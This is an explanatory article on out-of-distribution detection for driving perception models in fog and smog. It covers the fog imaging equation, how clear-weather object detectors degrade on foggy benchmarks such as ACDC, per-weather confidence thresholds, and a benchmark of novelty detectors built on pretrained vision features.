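# Out-of-distribution detection in fog and smog, and why a perception system may not notice weather it was never trained on

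## Fog, smog and the idea of an unfamiliar input

Out-of-distribution detection is the attempt to recognise, while a trained model is running, that an input is unlike the model's training data. It matters most where a wrong output can hurt someone, and much of the evidence about it comes from road vehicles. A car's software may learn to find other cars and pedestrians from thousands of sunny photographs and then encounter fog. If the car detects that the image is unfamiliar, it can slow down or hand control to a person. Otherwise it keeps driving, and its software may miss things on the road.

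A perception model is a trained model that turns sensor data into a description of the scene, such as boxes around objects or a label for each pixel. Its training distribution is the range and frequency of conditions from which its training data came. An input is in-distribution (ID) if it resembles what that distribution would produce, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not.

### What a perception model learns from

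To train an object detector, people first draw boxes around the objects in a large set of photographs and label each box. The model then predicts its own boxes, a formula measures how far they are from the human ones, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The procedure repeats this many times over the whole set. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors this way on 12,424 clear daytime images containing about 140,000 labelled cars, 17,000 people, 7,400 trucks and 2,700 buses. They left out bad weather on purpose so that they could test the detectors in it afterwards, but they point out that clear daytime scenes dominate the large driving datasets anyway.

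Images of fog are hard to collect because fog is unpredictable. Fewer people are out in it, so each image also contains fewer objects worth labelling. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, Mohamed and Huang (2026) could draw 270,000 clear training images from a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, but they had only 1,140 real foggy images.

This procedure does not reward a model for detecting that an image is unfamiliar. The error formula compares outputs with labels, and no training image is labelled "unfamiliar". Most models could not produce that output anyway. An image classifier usually ends in a step called softmax, which converts its raw scores into shares that add up to 1. These shares all go to known classes, whatever the image shows. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give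 the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

An object detector can also draw no box, which it learns to do for ordinary background such as tarmac and sky. It can therefore give the same output for a car almost hidden by fog as for an empty stretch of road.

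The usual tests do not expose the problem either, because developers often assume that training, test and run-time data all come from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the closed-world assumption. If a model is trained and tested only on clear days, its test score does not measure how well it performs in fog.

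### What fog does to the picture

The standard description of a foggy image is an equation that goes back to the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder. For each pixel,

I = J t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the brightness the camera would record in clear air, and I is what it records in fog. The transmission t is the fraction of light from the object that reaches the camera. It falls exponentially with the distance d, at a rate β that is higher in thicker fog. A is the airlight, daylight that the particles scatter into the camera, and it contributes more to the image as less of the object's light gets through.

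In this example, a dark car of brightness 0.2 is in front of a pale wall of brightness 0.6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (the brightest value the camera records). β is 0.02 per metre and the airlight is 0.8.

| Distance | Transmission | Dark car | Pale wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
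| 150 m | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Both surfaces drift towards 0.8. The airlight adds the same amount to each, so it cancels out of the difference between them, which is 0.4 times t. The car's edge against the wall fades, although the car does not get darker or change shape. This matters because a detector relies heavily on edges.

These numbers are realistic. Meteorologists put the limit of visibility at the distance where t has dropped to 0.05, which is roughly 3/β, or 150 m in this example. Visibility below 1 km counts as fog, and Mohamed and Huang class 150 m as moderate fog. They also estimated the airlight from more than 2,000 daytime photographs of real fog, and found averages of about 0.64 in one dataset and 0.85 in another.

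The equation is a simplification. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) used it to add artificial fog to clear street photographs. They note that a constant airlight is generally a fair assumption only by day, and that the exponential form requires fog of even thickness. Headlamps at night break the first condition, and drifting patches of fog break the second. They also treat haze and fog as essentially the same process of image formation, so one equation covers both.

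### Two kinds of shift in one street

Fog on a familiar street produces a covariate shift, which is a change in how inputs look while the objects and their labels stay the same. In Hodge and colleagues' notation, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, while p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input, does not. One of their examples is fog thicker than the designers allowed for.

A semantic shift is the appearance of a kind of object that the training labels did not include. An example is a horse walking down the same street in clear weather, when the labels covered only cars, buses, trucks and people. The image is as sharp as any in the training set, but the model has no correct label for the horse.

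The definition of covariate shift does not quite fit thick fog. In the worked example, the difference in brightness between car and wall at about 230 m falls below a single step in an image with 256 evenly spaced levels. The car is then no longer in the data, even if it is still labelled. Researchers who add fog to clear photographs usually keep the original boxes, as Mohamed and Huang did, so some boxes can surround objects that nobody could find in the foggy version.

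Researchers disagree on whether a covariate shift should count as out-of-distribution. Much of the detection literature is about new classes, as the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) shows. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) treats familiar objects with a changed appearance as in-distribution, because a good model should cope with them. By that standard, a detector that flags a foggy street has made a mistake. This is reasonable if the model does cope with fog. For a car whose perception may be failing, a wider definition that includes covariate shift is more useful, and under it both the fog and the horse are OOD.

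The two shifts can also occur together. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports tests in which the same change of conditions, such as different weather, affected both familiar and new objects. In those tests, methods that relied on information about the training distribution separated new objects from familiar ones about as well as random guessing.

### What is in the air, and what is on the list

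Fog consists of very small water droplets. Haze consists of extremely small dry particles, and smoke consists of small particles from combustion. Dust storms and dust haze are dust or sand that wind has raised from the ground. *Particle-related*, a page in the hazard list of the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), collects these World Meteorological Organization definitions under five entries.

Smog is not among the five. Des Voeux coined the word in 1905 for a natural fog contaminated by industrial pollutants, according to the American Meteorological Society's *Smog*. It now covers urban air pollution with or without fog. One main type forms from nitrogen oxides and hydrocarbons, mostly from car engines. The other is high in sulphur and comes from burning coal and fuel oil on a large scale. Both contain a variety of particles. Smog can therefore differ from fog, and from other smog, in colour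 and composition.

Engineers design from lists like this. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes how engineers usually write the ODD as a tree of categories, with weather as one branch, and derive requirements and test scenarios from it. If a condition isn't in the tree, it probably won't be tested.

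Suppose a team lists fog as a condition its car may meet but has no foggy images. Fog is then a known unknown, because the team knows about the gap and can respond, for example by collecting data, simulating fog with the equation above, or forbidding driving in it. Suppose also that the team never considered smog. If the car then drives into smog and its software treats the view as normal, smog is an unknown unknown. The term requires both that the designers did not anticipate the condition and that the system does not recognise it as unfamiliar. An OOD detector can flag a condition without having a label for it, so in principle it can catch smog even if no engineer thought about it, which is its main appeal.

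*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), a study of software that finds the runway for a landing aircraft, distinguishes leaving the operational design domain (ODD) from leaving the training distribution. If the ODD permits fog but the training images contain none, a foggy street is inside the ODD but still out-of-distribution (OOD). If the ODD excludes fog, a car that enters fog has left its ODD, and some part of the system has to notice.

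### Scores and thresholds

An OOD detector gives each input a familiarity score and flags the input when the score falls below a threshold. One of the simplest detectors appears in Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. A large general-purpose vision network converts every training image into a list of numbers, known as features, and the detector stores the average list. It scores a new image by the cosine of the angle between that image's list and the average. The cosine is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, and lower values mean a less familiar image. Other detectors use the perception model's own confidence as the score instead.

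Li and colleagues think both approaches are misconceived when the features or the confidence come from a model that learned only to tell known classes apart. Low confidence may mean only that an image is ambiguous between two known labels, like a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog. Features capture the differences that the training task required, and that task did not require telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

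Researchers grade detectors with two numbers. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector rates a random OOD input as less familiar than a random ID input; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means familiar.

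If the strangeness scores of clear images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of foggy images follow the same distribution shifted to mean 1, the difference between a random foggy score and a random clear one has mean 1 and standard deviation √2. That difference is positive about 76% of the time, so AUROC is 0.76. Accepting 95% of clear images requires a threshold of 1.64, and the detector then also accepts about 74% of foggy images (an FPR95 of 0.74), even though its AUROC looks respectable. With the means three units apart, AUROC rises to about 0.98 and FPR95 falls to about 0.09.

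Even the better detector is awkward to use frame by frame. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images flags the other 5%, so a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average. A threshold that flags only one clear image in a thousand reduces this to one about every hundred seconds, but it misses more than half of the foggy images. Because fog lasts for many frames, a monitor that pools the detector's scores over time can catch some of the fog that would otherwise be missed.

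Real detectors can do much worse than either curve shows. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used the distance between features to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped.

Dario and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Guerin and others, also call OOD detection at best a rough proxy for the model's mistakes. A model may handle thin haze well even when the detector flags it as unlike the training data, and it may miss a pedestrian on an ordinary sunny day.

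### What a flag can set off

The mildest response is to warn the driver, and US regulators have investigated whether Tesla's driver-assistance software does so soon enough when visibility drops. A car can also slow down, which reduces how far ahead it needs to see. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 97 m to stop from 100 km/h and about 35 m from 50 km/h. In the fog of the worked example, the difference between the dark car and the pale wall is about 0.06 at 97 m and 0.20 at 35 m.

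The system can go further by handing control to a person or stopping the car. A UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, the regulation requires a system that relies on a person as its fallback to check that the person is ready before it transfers control. If nobody responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe and controlled state. But a stationary car in fog is an obstacle for drivers approaching from behind, so designers have reason to require a score that indicates a much less familiar input before the car stops than before it sounds a chime.

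## Clear-weather object detectors tested in fog

The worse a car's perception model performs in fog, the more the car needs a warning about fog. To measure that performance, researchers train a model on clear-weather images and then run it, unchanged, on labelled foggy images. The foggy images come from cameras in real fog or from software that adds fog to clear photographs, and both sources have drawbacks.

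### Real fog and added fog

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, contains images of real fog. To build it, Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues (2021) filmed Swiss roads in fog, rain and snow and at night, then labelled 4,006 images split evenly between the four conditions. They also drove each route in clear daylight and used GPS to pair each image with a clear view of the same place. Annotators could consult the clear view and the original video to label parts of a foggy image that nobody could make out from that image alone, and a separate mask marks those parts.

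*Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) points out that real fog datasets usually do not record visibility in metres. A detector's score on such images therefore does not show the visibility at which it stops working.

Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool made Foggy Cityscapes by adding artificial fog to Cityscapes, a set of street photographs taken in clear weather. The fog equation they used needs the distance to every pixel, which they estimated from pairs of photographs taken side by side. They made five versions, with visibility from about 600 m down to 50 m. The street, traffic and labels are the same in each version, so any difference in a model's score comes from the fog.

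Artificial fog differs from real fog in other ways besides the uneven patches and night-time lighting that the equation omits. Sunny photographs keep their sharp shadows, which look wrong in fog. Only 550 of the 3,475 finely labelled Cityscapes images passed the team's checks for an overcast sky and a plausible airlight. The equation doesn't add halos around headlamps or droplets on the windscreen, and the traffic is still clear-day traffic. It also fades the photograph's sensor noise along with the scene. A real camera adds noise after the light has come through the fog, so images of distant cars have less noise in artificial fog than in real fog.

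There may be limits to what a model can learn from artificial fog. Researchers took a model trained on clear images, trained it further on 498 artificially foggy ones, and tested it on 101 real foggy photographs. The further training raised its mean intersection over union (the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over object types) only from 34.9% to 37.8%.

### Five detectors trained on clear days

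Mahin and colleagues took five detectors trained on clear-weather images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, and tested them on ACDC. Three belong to the YOLO family, which predicts all its boxes in one pass over the image. The fourth, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each one. The fifth, DETR, uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models.

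They scored each detector by mean average precision. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and the area it shares with the true box is more than half the area the two cover together. Average precision summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds for each class, and the mean gives cars, buses, trucks and people equal weight. The table shows how far the scores fell from their clear-weather level.

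| Detector | Clear score | Drop in fog | Drop in rain | Drop in snow | Drop at night | Drop for people in fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% | 13% |
| YOLOv8m | 0.67 | 0% | 25% | 23% | 53% | 10% |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% | 10% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% | 9% |
| DETR | 0.28 | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% | 11% |

The average score is misleading because it makes fog look almost harmless. YOLO11m's score for people fell from 0.64 to 0.57 in fog, but its score for buses rose from 0.62 to 0.69, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. Buses count for a quarter of the average, though the 490 foggy images contain only 23 of them. Detecting one more or one fewer changes the recall for buses by four percentage points, so the rise probably means little.

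The baseline is also a problem because the clear images come from American roads and the foggy ones from Swiss roads, with different cameras and traffic. The foggy images average about 0.5 people each, compared with 1.2 in the clear test set, so they may show emptier and easier roads. Testing the detectors on ACDC's own clear views would have separated the effect of fog from the effect of a new country.

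Models that label every pixel did much worse on ACDC. Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues report that HRNet, trained on clear Cityscapes images, scored 80.4% on Cityscapes and 38.4% in ACDC's fog. But fog cannot explain all of that drop. DeepLabv3+ scored 45.7% in the same fog after training on Cityscapes and 68.7% after training on ACDC's fog. It scored 65.2% after training only on ACDC's rain images and 58.5% after training only on its night images. Neither of those versions trained on fog, but both trained on images from the same camera and country as the test. That suggests the camera and location explain much of the gap, although rain also brings grey skies and low contrast, as fog does.

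For people, even the version trained on fog scored only 53.5% in fog, while the versions trained and tested on night, rain or snow scored between 67% and 78%. The ACDC team think the cause is probably low contrast combined with the few pixels that a distant person covers.

### How a distant person drops out of the output

In the earlier example of a dark car against a pale wall, 50 m of fog cut the difference in brightness from 0.40 to 0.15. The first layers of a typical detector respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so their responses shrink in the same proportion.

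Many networks then standardise each response, using a mean and a standard deviation stored during training, and pass on only positive values. Suppose the stored mean for an edge response is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.10. In clear air the car's edge becomes (0.40 − 0.20)/0.10 = 2, a strong signal. At 50 m in the fog it becomes about −0.5, so the next layer receives zero even though the edge is still in the image. A real network combines thousands of such responses, so its confidence in an object usually fades gradually.

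Distance makes this worse by shrinking objects in the image. With a typical lens, a person half a metre wide might span 10 pixels at 50 m and 5 at 100 m, while a lorry 2.5 m wide still spans 25 pixels at 100 m. A distant person is therefore both faint and small, and produces fewer responses in the detector to begin with. Once the detector's confidence falls below its threshold, often around 0.25, it discards the box.

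Training on fog can prevent some of this, because the network then learns from weaker edges. On Foggy Cityscapes, a model trained only on clear images quickly got worse as the fog thickened. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool found that models trained further on one density of fog performed well in anything lighter but got worse in thicker fog. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) treated four densities of added fog separately and reported recall about 15% above its baseline.

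*Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) tested drone detection in camera images at ten levels of fog. A detector trained without fog lost nearly all its confident correct detections from the fourth level onward, while a version trained with fog still made confident correct detections at every level. The drones were therefore still detectable in the images, at least by a network that had learned what they look like in fog.

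### A missed object has no confidence score

If a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and so no confidence value that could serve as a warning. The boxes it does produce can still fit their objects well. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found that recall fell much more sharply than precision as fog thickened. In this drone study, the remaining boxes overlapped the true objects by about 0.75 on average at every fog level, even as recall collapsed.

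The effect was milder in Mahin and colleagues' road data. YOLO11m's recall for people fell from 55% on the clear images to 45% in fog, but its precision fell only from 75% to 72%, so someone who looked only at its boxes would see little difference.

A detector's average confidence can rise in fog even though it finds fewer objects. Suppose it finds four cars in clear air with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, an average of 0.65. In fog, the confidences for the two nearer cars drop to 0.8 and 0.6, and those for the two distant cars fall below the detection threshold, so the detector no longer reports them. The average for the two remaining cars is 0.70.

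Mahin and colleagues checked the detectors' confidence with the expected calibration error, which groups boxes by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its boxes that are correct. For the YOLO detectors, the error was about 0.02 on clear images and slightly lower in fog. In fog, it rose from 0.20 to 0.24 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.53 for DETR. The researchers interpreted the YOLO result as a sign of more reliable confidence in bad weather. But the calculation includes only boxes that the detector drew, so missed objects don't affect it. If a detector draws ten boxes around pedestrians with confidence 0.9 and nine are correct, the error is zero even if it missed 81 other pedestrians.

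*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point: "A missed vehicle has no box to score." It also gives an example of a box with a misleading score, from an ACDC night scene in which Faster R-CNN labelled a train as a bus with confidence 0.999.

A model that labels every pixel gives a confidence everywhere, even where a person has disappeared, but this did not help much on the ACDC dataset. The dataset's evaluation score rewards low confidence on the parts of an image that people could not make out and high confidence elsewhere. In fog, DeepLabv3+ scored 66.4% with its own softmax confidence and 68.7% with confidence set to 100% everywhere.

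### The weakest fog that makes a detector fail

*Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Pettersen and Zhu, 2026) measures how much fog it takes for a detector to start failing, which a benchmark with a few fixed fog levels cannot show. For each image, Pettersen and Zhu run the detector on the clear version and record the label and position of its best-recognised object. They then add fog in steps of 2.5% of the maximum strength until the label changes or the box no longer matches. The fog strength at that step is the first-failure intensity, and the detector's score is the average over all images.

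The test used 100 images, 60 from dashcams and 40 from a general photo collection. The averages for fog were 0.70 for Faster R-CNN, 0.61 for YOLOv11s, 0.59 for YOLOv5s and 0.54 for Detectron2.

Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on Faster R-CNN is dangerous above 70% fog, though they acknowledge that a safe limit has to account for how much the results vary. That limit is too high, because 70% is the average fog level at which the detector first fails, and it fails earlier on many images. The standard deviation was 18 percentage points, so if the values roughly follow a normal distribution, the detector fails on about one image in six before the fog reaches 52%. Detectron2, whose results varied more, fails on the same share of images before 29%.

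The method also follows only one object per image. If that object is a large car nearby, a pedestrian further away can disappear much earlier without affecting the result. The fog scale is not tied to visibility in metres, so nobody can yet turn the 52% figure into a rule for real roads.

Average confidence declined smoothly as the fog thickened, but a car cannot easily use that decline as a warning. This is because the experiment started from a clear view of each object, and a car in fog may never have had one.

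### Which weather and light a detector can handle

Bad conditions often occur together, and a limit for fog alone does not cover fog at dusk. Li, Cao and colleagues therefore use a method called ALONSO to map a detector's capability boundary. This boundary separates the combinations of conditions in which the detector meets a set requirement from those in which it does not.

Researchers took 7,481 labelled images from KITTI, a driving dataset, and added fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, each at nine levels. Combining up to three effects at once gave 4,201 settings. Fog at full strength corresponds to a visibility of about 50 m, and at half strength to about 100 m.

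The requirement was an F1 score of at least 0.65 for vehicles, where

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of vehicles found, FP is the number of false boxes, and FN is the number of vehicles missed. This standard is lenient, because a detector that draws no false boxes can reach 0.65 while missing 52% of the vehicles.

| Detector | F1 on clear images | Settings that met the requirement | F1 at half-strength fog, lowest light |
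|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 3,007 (72%) | 0.643 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 2,266 (54%) | 0.663 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 489 (12%) | 0.667 |

In the last column, only the detector with the best clear-weather score fails, so a ranking from clear days does not hold for every combination. The boundary also differs between detectors. When the researchers used one detector's map to predict another's results, the share of wrong decisions rose from about 1% to 34.5%.

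Testing every combination is slow, so ALONSO tests a few and estimates the rest. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at an untested setting from nearby results and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tests the setting expected to resolve the most uncertain cases across the map. With three effects at once, the method stopped after an average of 69 tests out of 729. In 188 of 190 trials, it misclassified at most 5% of the passing settings and at most 5% of the failing ones. In the other two trials, very few settings failed, and the method missed one of them.

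Predictions for a new image were weaker. Using similar images from the same drive, ALONSO classified 78% of the weather settings correctly, and 82% after four tests on the new image. It still wrongly passed 16% of the settings in which the detector failed. All the weather was artificial, and Li, Cao and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries hold in natural weather on a new route. A car would also need to measure the current fog and light to find its place on the map, which does not cover smog or dust.

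### A confidence threshold for each type of weather

Since fog lowers the confidence of real objects, one remedy is to lower the threshold in fog and keep more of the faint boxes. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, do this with a bound on the share of objects missed. They use conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled calibration images. For each type of weather, it picks the highest threshold τ that satisfies

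n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

Here n is the number of calibration images, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the miss budget, which the team set at 20%. The second term allows for the detector missing every object in the next image. With about 128 foggy calibration images, R(τ) can be at most 19.4%.

An unmodified YOLOv8x detector was tested on DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, it missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate thresholds kept the share of missed objects between 18.8% and 19.4% in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. In night images from BDD100K, keeping missed objects within the allowed limit produced far more false boxes, between 43 and 117 per image.

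It may be impossible to keep the share of missed objects much below 20%. Even with the threshold close to zero, the detector produced no box for 11% to 18% of the objects, so adjusting the threshold cannot recover them.

The method also depends on knowing the weather. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify it from the camera image alone, but their estimators did not isolate fog. A car with the same difficulty could apply the wrong threshold in fog, where the single threshold failed.

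The guarantee also assumes that a new image is like a random draw from the calibration images for that weather. Suppose 90% of the foggy calibration images show thin fog, in which the detector misses 15% of objects, and 10% show dense fog, in which it misses 60%. The average miss rate is 19.5%, just under the budget for a large calibration set, but a car that spends an hour in dense fog will miss 60% of objects during that hour.

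Taylor and colleagues also propose a rule that does not use a weather label. It keeps a box if the estimated probability that the box contains a real object is at least 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the number of false alarms a designer would accept to avoid one miss. For λ = 10, the cut-off is 9.1%. The team fitted the probability estimates on BDD100K, and these estimates were too low in DAWN's fog, where 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real. The rule would therefore discard some boxes in fog that the designer would want to keep.

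The original formula gives no threshold for weather the team has no images of. With no images of smog, for example, n is 0 and the left-hand side equals 1, which exceeds any useful budget. Even three images are too few at a budget of 20%, because 1/(n + 1) alone is 25%. The car would have to use the threshold for fog or sand instead, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

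## A benchmark of novelty detectors on foggy street scenes

A team with no images of smog cannot set a confidence threshold for it. An OOD detector avoids this problem in principle, because it needs only images of familiar conditions. To test this on street scenes, Keser and colleagues fitted a range of detectors to clear images from Cityscapes, then measured how well each one separated clear images from those with fog, rain, lens flare or new objects.

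In most of the tests, the familiar images came from the Cityscapes validation set, which the team had not used for fitting. The foggy images came from Foggy Cityscapes, which shows the same streets with artificial fog. For rain and flare, the team used Bravo, a collection of artificially altered Cityscapes images. Bravo also includes street scenes into which a generative model has painted new objects. The Lost and Found dataset contains real photographs of German streets with obstacles such as lost cargo on the road. For real fog, night, rain and snow, the team used ACDC.

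### Scores from the perception model

Seven of the detectors are established methods that compute their score S from the perception model, here a DeepLabv3+ network trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel. For each class k, the network computes a raw score f_k, called a logit, which softmax converts into a share p_k. In the formulas below, a higher S means a more familiar input.

The maximum logit is the largest raw score, and the energy score combines all of them:

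S(max logit) = max_k f_k

S(energy) = log Σ_k exp(f_k)

If the logits are 5, 1 and 0, the maximum is 5 and the energy score is 5.02. If fog shrinks the logits to 3, 0.6 and 0, the scores fall to 3 and 3.13. Both methods therefore work only if fog makes the logits smaller, which may not happen. For example, a pale wall in fog might get a high logit for "sky".

ODIN uses the largest softmax share, with two changes. It nudges every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the confidence of the predicted class, and it divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000:

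x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p_max(x))

S(ODIN) = max_k exp(f_k(x′)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x′)/T)

The nudge tends to raise the score more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

The nearest-neighbour method works with features instead of logits. If z is the list of features for a new image and z_(k) is the k-th closest list from the training images, then

S(nearest neighbour) = −‖z − z_(k)‖.

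GradNorm measures how strongly the weights W in the network's last layer would respond to training that pushed the output towards an even split between all C classes. With u for the even split and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ,

S(GradNorm) = ‖∂KL(u‖p)/∂W‖₁ = (Σ_i |z_i|) · (Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|).

The right-hand side multiplies the total size of the features by the distance of the output from an even split. Suppose the output shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 in both clear air and fog, but the features shrink from a total of 40 to 24. The second factor stays at 1.13, so the score drops from 45 to 27 even though the network's confidence is unchanged.

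DeepLabv3+ computes logits for every pixel, and Keser and colleagues do not describe how they combined the logits into one score per image. That choice can affect the results.

### Density models on pretrained features

The team's own monitors use features from a large pretrained vision network and do not use the perception model. The networks are CLIP, which was trained to match 400 million images with text, DINO and DINOv2, which were trained on images without labels, and Grounding DINO, which was trained to find objects that a text describes. All of them were trained on much more varied images than a street-scene model, so their features may preserve differences that such a model does not need to represent.

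The monitor then estimates a density over the features of the clear training images and uses it as the familiarity score. The density is high where those features are common and low where they are rare.

A density model can reveal a change that the simpler comparison with the average feature list would miss. Suppose one feature reflects how many buildings are in view and has a standard deviation of 10 across clear images, while another reflects haziness and has a standard deviation of only 0.1. If fog shifts the haziness feature by 0.5, the image's distance from the average hardly changes, because a typical clear image is already about 10 away. But the shift is five standard deviations for that feature, so a density model that has learned both spreads assigns the image a density about 270,000 times lower.

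One of the team's density models is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped clouds:

p(z) = Σ_k π_k N(z; μ_k, Σ_k).

Each cloud has a weight π_k, a centre μ_k and a covariance Σ_k, which describes its shape. The fit can easily go wrong because, with Grounding DINO's 768 features, a single covariance has 295,296 separate entries, while the Cityscapes training set has 2,975 images.

The other main option is a normalizing flow, a neural network g that learns a reversible map from the features to a standard normal distribution. The density of a feature list z is then

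p(z) = N(g(z); 0, I) · |det J|,

where J contains the derivatives of g and corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes space. For a single feature with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5, the map is g(z) = (z − 3)/0.5 and the correction is 2. The density is 0.80 at z = 3 and 0.0003 at z = 5.

With hundreds of features, the flow works in layers. Each layer leaves half of the features, x₁, unchanged and uses them to rescale and shift the other half:

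y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁).

The functions s and t are small neural networks. This form is easy to reverse, and the logarithm of its stretching correction is the sum of the values of s. Stacking several layers, with the features reordered between layers, lets the flow capture complicated relationships among the features.

On a data-centre graphics processor, the larger Grounding DINO network processed 16 full-size images a second, while CLIP's fastest version processed 64. Keser and colleagues suggest checking only every few frames to reduce the computation, which would be reasonable for fog because it rarely sets in from one frame to the next.

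### What the detectors recognised

The table shows results for the densest fog in the test and for other changes. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, so lower is better. "Flow" means a normalizing flow applied to the named network's features. The ImageNet network was trained only to classify ordinary photographs.

| Detector | Fog: AUROC | Fog: FPR95 | Artificial rain: FPR95 | Lost and Found: FPR95 | Painted-in objects: FPR95 |
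|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Maximum logit | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| ODIN | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| GradNorm | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, flow | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, flow | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Grounding DINO, flow | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

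The energy score separated foggy images from clear ones no better than chance. GradNorm did nearly as well on fog as the best pretrained features, although it uses the same perception model as the energy score. But GradNorm failed on painted-in objects, so a good result on weather does not imply a good result on new objects.

The size of the pretraining dataset does not explain the fog results either. An ordinary ImageNet network accepted 25% of the foggy images, while a CLIP network of the same type accepted 53%. CLIP did better only with new objects.

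The choice of density model made a large difference. With Grounding DINO features, comparing each image with the average feature list gave an FPR95 of 0.38 in the same fog. A Gaussian mixture reduced it to 0.17 and a flow to 0.00.

The densest fog in this test was only moderate. Keser and colleagues label their two fog levels 0.05 and 0.2 without explaining the scale. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) uses the same dataset and gives its levels as 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. These match the β of the fog equation, where visibility is about 3/β, so they correspond to 600, 300 and 150 m. A β of 0.2 would mean a visibility of 15 m, which is thicker fog than in any version of Foggy Cityscapes. The labels are therefore probably ten times too high, and the perfect score applies to a visibility of about 150 m.

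In the lightest fog, with a visibility of about 600 m on this reading, the larger Grounding DINO network with a flow had an AUROC of 0.86 and an FPR95 of 0.36. DINOv2 did much worse. Even with a flow, three of its four versions accepted more than 80% of these images, and the fourth accepted 77%.

DINOv2's training collection included Cityscapes and ACDC, so a lack of street scenes cannot explain its poor result. The cause may be its training method, which rewards the model for producing similar features for differently altered copies of an image, including copies with changed colour and contrast. Features that barely change under such alterations help a model recognise objects in fog but make the fog itself harder to detect. The benchmark did not test this explanation.

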